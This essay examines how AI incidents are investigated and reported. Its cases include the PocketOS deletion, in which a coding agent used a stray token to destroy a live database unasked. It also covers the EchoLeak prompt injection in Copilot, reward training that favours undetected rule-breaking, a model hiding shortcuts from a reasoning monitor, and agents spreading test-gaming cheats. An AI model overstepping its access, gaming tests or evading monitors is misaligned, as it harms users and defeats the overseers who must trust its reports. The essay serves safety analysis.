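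*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, several of whom have worked on the database, describes two entries about the same make of car. In one, the car braked unexpectedly on a highway; in the other, it misread a stop sign. Reports of such incidents often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds that someone applying a taxonomy might file both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, although one car failed to detect something and the other misunderstood what it saw.

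The example itself lost some detail in the retelling. The second entry's title in the database describes a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, so there may have been no stop sign and no collision.

Even a legal duty to report would leave gaps, because some facts can't be recovered. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may not have logged the right things, or that someone may have destroyed the logs.

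Since 2023 the editors have also tagged official responses to incidents, hoping that companies would supply what the press could not. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents then in the database. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements in which a company voluntarily acknowledged the incident, and none of those companies explained what it had learned. Other companies blamed someone else. For example, when software for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers had been able to tailor it to their own practice.

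Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. One organisation had both built and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents where both the developer and the deployer were unknown, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it rests on 48 incidents and the responses differ in kind. The makers of the deepfakes were anonymous, so the responses in those cases came from victims, parents and legislators.

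Richards and colleagues conclude that the database is more useful for studying how society reacts to AI failures than for learning how to prevent them. They cite Macrae's study of the Uber crash as an unusual case where public reports did support deeper lessons, and attribute this to the official investigations.

### The records an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools such as a browser or an email account. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three types and list the records that would help an investigator test each one.

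| Type of cause | What it includes | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback; training methods; the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt); the code connecting the model to its tools (the scaffolding) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, records of recent changes |
| Contextual factors | An unclear or conflicting task; faulty or excessive tools; missing, false or malicious information | User prompts, the web pages and emails the agent read, details of each tool and its errors |
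| Cognitive errors | Failing to notice something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, or carrying out the choice badly | Reasoning traces, the agent's responses and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" as a label for flaws in what the agent visibly does, without assuming that it thinks like a person. The other two types of cause lead to these errors. For example, an agent adding a payment system to a website might overlook existing code and write a duplicate. An investigator would then ask whether the scaffolding had cut off part of the file, or whether the instructions had been vague.

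The records in the last row help with all three types. Without them, an investigator could do little to identify a cognitive error except rerun the same version of the model under the same conditions. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, may misrepresent what drove its behaviour.

Several harmless-looking factors can combine to cause an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The company said afterwards that each change in the update had looked beneficial, but that together they may have caused the flattery. This was only a hypothesis, even though OpenAI had full access to its own records.

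Outsiders have much less information. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that would make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. They told Microsoft, which fixed the weakness.

Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the failure from public information. One system factor was the scaffolding, which had neither caught the malicious email nor stopped the data from leaving, but its design was secret. The main contextual factor was that an outsider could put text into an inbox that Copilot read, though it was unclear which kinds of email would have worked. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own, or that it identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.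 Nobody outside Microsoft could tell which, and the two errors could need different repairs, so outsiders could not judge how well Microsoft's repair would keep working.

They recommend that incident reports include the exact version of the model and a redacted log, and that companies keep the full logs for investigators. But in 2025 Anthropic deleted most business customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If a harm was discovered after two months, the evidence might already be gone.

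Ezell and colleagues' list of causes also has no place for a rushed release, a missing safety team or a manager who ignored a warning. The system for classifying aviation accidents that inspired their framework does cover management and supervision, as well as the pilot's actions. An investigator could fill in the framework's whole table and still have only the technical part of a second story.

### What the law makes companies report

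Three recent laws require some AI companies to report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares what triggers the duty to report under each law.

The EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", meaning events that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition excludes near misses. Article 73 requires reports within 2 days for the infrastructure cases, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

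California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

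New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses California's definition. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

So California and New York require reports of one narrow kind of near miss. If a developer lost control of a model and regained it before anyone got hurt, the loss of control alone would not trigger a report. EchoLeak, as the researchers demonstrated it, also would not have met the EU's definition on the ground of harm to health, property or infrastructure.

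All three laws define an incident by its phenotype. The most explicit demands for information about causes are in the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The European Commission's reporting template for those models includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root causes to a final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions like these can produce uninformative answers without guidance or a formal investigation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s proposed reporting framework instead offers set categories of cause, including "human error", though reporters can also describe failures in the data, model or system.

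### Should reporting be compulsory?

Billings doubted that mandatory reporting works. Some of its advocates claim that people will protect themselves if reporting is voluntary, but he expected people to protect themselves under a mandatory system too. Colorado's mandatory hospital system had received 17 reports in two years. He thought all reporting ends up voluntary, because people can always decide that the small print does not apply to them. He also doubted that a shortage of reports was medicine's main problem, because hospitals already knew that mishaps with certain drugs, such as potassium chloride, kept happening.

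Fear of lawsuits can also leave a report with little content. One participant explained that hospitals told staff to record only bare facts, because courts could obtain the reports. If a patient fell and said there had been water on the floor, the staff member could quote the patient but not conclude that the water caused the fall. Billings said that the ASRS, by contrast, sought pilots' opinions.

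Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries and found more support for mandates. When US states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, according to a 2023 study they cite. The wording of the laws also mattered, because some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

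Voluntary systems can also fail because too few companies take part. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a system modeled on the ASRS, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim see similar obstacles in AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes.

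Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase go further in a 2025 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, they want mandatory reporting of all AI incidents, however minor, and of near misses. This could reveal harms that seem trivial individually but are serious in total. It could also produce more reports than the authorities can handle, and Billings's experience suggests that many reports would contain little detail.

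Much of this dispute arises because reporting serves different purposes. The fall in identity theft suggests that companies behave better when they must disclose their failures, but it does not show that anyone learned why the breaches happened. Billings wanted to learn, so he needed people to write freely. He did not object to mandatory accident reporting, which aviation also has, and regarded the two systems as complementary. Wei and Heim likewise suggest that accountability and learning may need separate systems, since the threat of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires.

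That is the better arrangement for AI as well. Companies should have to report serious harm to a regulator that can demand their logs and publish at least some of what it finds. A separate body with no power to punish should collect reports of near misses in confidence. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation, though, because only a few companies make frontier models. Many reports about them would be as recognisable as one about the Boeing 747 that Billings recalled seeing stuck in the mud at a Chicago airport, which left him wondering how anyone could disguise a report of it.

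Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI is at all similar, laws that require reports only after an injury will miss most of the evidence. Automatic monitoring alone is not enough to find the rest. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents. The warning signs may also be scattered among the developer, the cloud provider and the business using the model, with none of them seeing all the signs.

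Billings was not sure that anyone could design a single reporting system for all of medicine, because too many groups had a stake in it, but he thought a system for one part of medicine might be feasible. General-purpose AI has an even wider range of users, so it might be best to start a near-miss system with a single use, such as coding, where software engineers would report what their coding agents nearly did.

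## Does the method still work when an AI agent is what failed?

Coding agents have also caused actual harm. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them.

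### Three culprits

Some accounts blamed the agent. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Jake Cooper, the chief executive of Railway, which hosted the database, referred to a "rogue customer AI", according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

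Others blamed PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. In *Flipping the bozo bit on flips the learning off*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) observed that many people reacted to the news by deciding Crane was a "bozo".

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the day after the deletion, Crane blames his suppliers, Cursor and Railway. His account is the fullest of the three, and he says it "isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API". But he says little about PocketOS's own choices. He does not explain, for example, why the newest backup he could recover was three months old.

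### What the evidence supports

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing. The data was stored on a "volume", a disk that Railway hosted. Programs send commands to Railway through its API and identify themselves with a token, which works like a password.

| What happened | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| The agent meets a login problem and decides to fix it by deleting a volume. | By its own later account, it guessed that this would affect only staging. |
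| It searches for a token and finds one in an unrelated file. | PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. |
| It sends one command, and the live database disappears. | The API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours. |
| The backups seem to disappear too. | An old part of the API passed the deletion on to them, so customers could no longer see them. |
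| PocketOS falls back on the three-month-old copy. | More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover the data. |

Railway did recover the data, and Crane reported on Sunday that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. Much of the harm therefore came from the time it took to find out that the data still existed. Until then, Crane had been helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

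This reconstruction relies mainly on accounts by Crane and by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and both had reasons to blame someone else. Crane says every Railway token had unlimited permissions, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but admits Railway didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes mostly limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token for the live project might still have let the agent delete the volume.

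Crane also writes that the agent broke every safety rule it had been given. But one rule the agent quoted forbade destructive "git commands" (git is a tool for managing versions of code). The agent deleted the database without using git, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though a careful engineer would still have understood the rule's purpose. Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can block commands that might destroy live systems, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains why those guardrails did not stop the deletion.

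Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion requested through the API, and it also delays deleting the backups. This protects customers whether the request comes from an agent, a faulty script or a tired engineer.

### "Like this guy did"

Hochstein uses the case to warn against what Cook and Woods called "distancing through differencing" in 2006. People hear about an accident, focus on how the victims differ from themselves, and conclude that they have nothing to learn. Cook and Woods's example was a chemical fire at an American factory. A similar fire had occurred earlier at one of the company's overseas plants, but the American staff had blamed it on less skilled and less careful workers. After the American fire, people on another shift at the same factory blamed the lower skills of the shift on duty.

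One of Railway's customers did something similar in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, replying that people should be fine if they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". But Crane thought the key only managed web domains, so to rule out the same accident, other customers would have to check what each of their stored tokens can do.

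The same forum may have carried an earlier warning. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a user called johanstivenrengifo wrote that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database disk when asked to analyse a connection error. The post, apparently from about March 2026, drew no replies, and the claim is unconfirmed.

Hochstein goes too far in calling "they should have known" incoherent on the ground that nobody can be blamed for not knowing something. A company that holds other firms' bookings has some duty to find out whether its backups would survive, and Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS can be partly responsible for the accident, and others should still learn from it.

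Hochstein draws on Cook and Woods but does not use the terms "first story" and "second story". Crane makes a similar distinction between the "surface story" and "systemic failures". Sorting their accounts into first and second stories is an interpretation.

### Amazon blames the user

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that helps customers track their costs went down in one region. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes without oversight and that the outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's article *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the error, but pointed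 out that an AI agent had made it.

Amazon's remedy covered more than the user involved. It made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the old arrangements had done too little to limit the effects of one person's mistake.

Amazon's shopping site then had several outages in early 2026. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), an internal briefing note listed new uses of generative AI without settled safeguards among the contributing factors. Amazon said publicly that only one incident had involved AI tools, and that the cause, unrelated to AI, was that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. Roytburg reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) that an AI agent had taken inaccurate advice from an old wiki. If so, a second story would include the neglected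 wiki and the reasons somebody trusted the agent's advice.

Cooper blamed a customer's AI, and Amazon, which had promoted Kiro heavily, blamed a user. Both blamed a part of the system other than their own product. Both companies also repaired their own systems, and those repairs are better evidence of what they had learned than their statements about blame.

### Can a model be locally rational?

When Woods and colleagues described the limits behind local rationality in 1994, they had machine problem-solvers in mind as well as people, but applying the principle to a modern AI agent goes beyond what they wrote.

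Much of the method still works. An investigator can use the records that Ezell and colleagues list to reconstruct the situation the agent faced. If the PocketOS agent did believe that the deletion would stay within staging, its repair was reckless but understandable. The remedy would include showing agents clearly which environment a volume belongs to.

But the principle was developed for people who mean to do the job well. Cook and Woods could assume that an anaesthetist did not want to harm the patient. A model may have acquired aims during training that its developers never intended. If it deleted a storage volume in pursuit of such an aim, a clearer label would not have prevented the deletion and would only have made the volume easier to find.

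*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains how such behaviour could arise. The paper responds to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. Baum considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If success is worth 10 points and breaking a rule raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, the violation gains the agent 4 points on average. If the monitor catches one violation in five and deducts 10 points, the average penalty is only 2 points. This training therefore favours breaking the rule, and the agent can come to treat rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. Further training to behave well may not fix this, because an agent that can recognise such training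 may learn to follow the rules only during it.

This also suggests a reply to the objection. Training belongs in the second story, at the blunt end, because the developer chose the rewards and the monitor. An investigator who finds that a model was pursuing the wrong aim can ask why training rewarded that aim.

The reply is right, but it leaves two problems. First, Baum's analysis shows how a bad aim could develop, but an investigator can't use it to determine whether a particular model has one. The PocketOS deletion is consistent with both a clumsy attempt to help and a habit of finishing tasks by any available means. Second, an investigator who is free to assume any aim can make any action look rational, so the explanation needs evidence of the aim other than the action itself.

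The usual remedies may also fail with an AI agent. When a confusing display misleads an anaesthetist, a better display usually helps, because the anaesthetist wants to use it properly. An agent with a bad goal may look for a way around each improvement. The investigator then needs methods from security, where designers assume an opponent. In that case, Railway's delayed deletion would be more useful than a clearer warning.

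### The agent as a witness

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as a confession, with the agent "on the record, in writing".

The agent's own account of the deletion is weak evidence. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an angry user, when the outcome was already known. It may have put together a plausible explanation from the record of its actions, as an outsider could. The account is also a first story, because it lists what the agent should have done and omits the token's excessive permissions, the API that deleted immediately and the loss of the backups. An investigator can take hypotheses from it, such as the guess about staging, and then test them.

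Reasoning written before an action avoids the problem of hindsight but can still leave out what mattered. Google gave an example when it released Gemini 4 Argon (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). In one small training run, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

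An investigator who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, such words stayed about as common as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. The change appeared in one small run that contributed to no released model, and even at the end the model mentioned most of its shortcuts. Reasoning traces are still worth reading, but the absence of suspicious words doesn't show that a model took no shortcuts.

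Investigators of AI agents have an advantage that partly makes up for this. If the logs survive, they can rerun the model many times from a point just before the failure and count how often it does the same thing. They can then change one detail and count again. Investigators of human error can't do this, because an anaesthetist can't repeat the same operation with no memory of the first. Gerson and Aditya used this approach, called resampling, in a short project on why models cheat at chess and noughts and crosses. They worked with GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro through the companies' APIs, and describe their findings as preliminary, partly because they could not look inside the models.

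In the PocketOS case, an investigator could rebuild the staging environment with dummy data and remove the token, or extend the rule about git to cover all destructive commands. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports trying this.

### When the cause is in the group

Repeated trials can also show that the cause lies outside the individual agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

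When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that marked each member's previous work "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

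Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. An accepted cheat may have shown agents that cheating was allowed and how to do it, and a rejected cheat would still show them how.

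In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first exposure, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

A first story about one of these agents would be that it broke a clear rule. The second story would include the faulty test, the sentence about acceptance and the shared file, all of which people could change. Vaid explains the results through social psychology rather than accident research, so this reading is also an inference. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and a planted cheat, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. The figures do not show how often cheating starts in ordinary work.

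The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Replacing a model may remove the problem, unlike replacing Vasquez. But which model is better may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Copies, replacements and irreversible failures

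In the hospital cases, much of the safety came from practitioners with different habits and experience, who might notice what others had missed. Copies of one model can share the same blind spot, so a flaw found at one company may be present at thousands of others. But in Vaid's experiment, the reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, and it rejected nearly every cheat. A different role was enough to change the model's behaviour there, but a company would need to test this before relying on one copy to check another.

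Developers also replace models quickly. PocketOS's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in April, and by November Vaid was testing Opus 5.5. A finding about how one version responds to an instruction may be out of date before the investigation ends. Findings about the surrounding system stay useful longer, because access tokens with too many permissions and deletions that nobody can undo will be dangerous with the next model too. That is a practical reason to investigate them first.

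To learn from accidents, people must also be able to recover from them. Railway could restore a database, and Uber could remove a delay from its software before testing again. Baum warns that if AI systems become capable of causing major harm, people may not be able to recover from even one case in which a model evades its monitor. Investigators would then have to learn from near misses, and they would find fewer of them if a model had learned to hide its violations.
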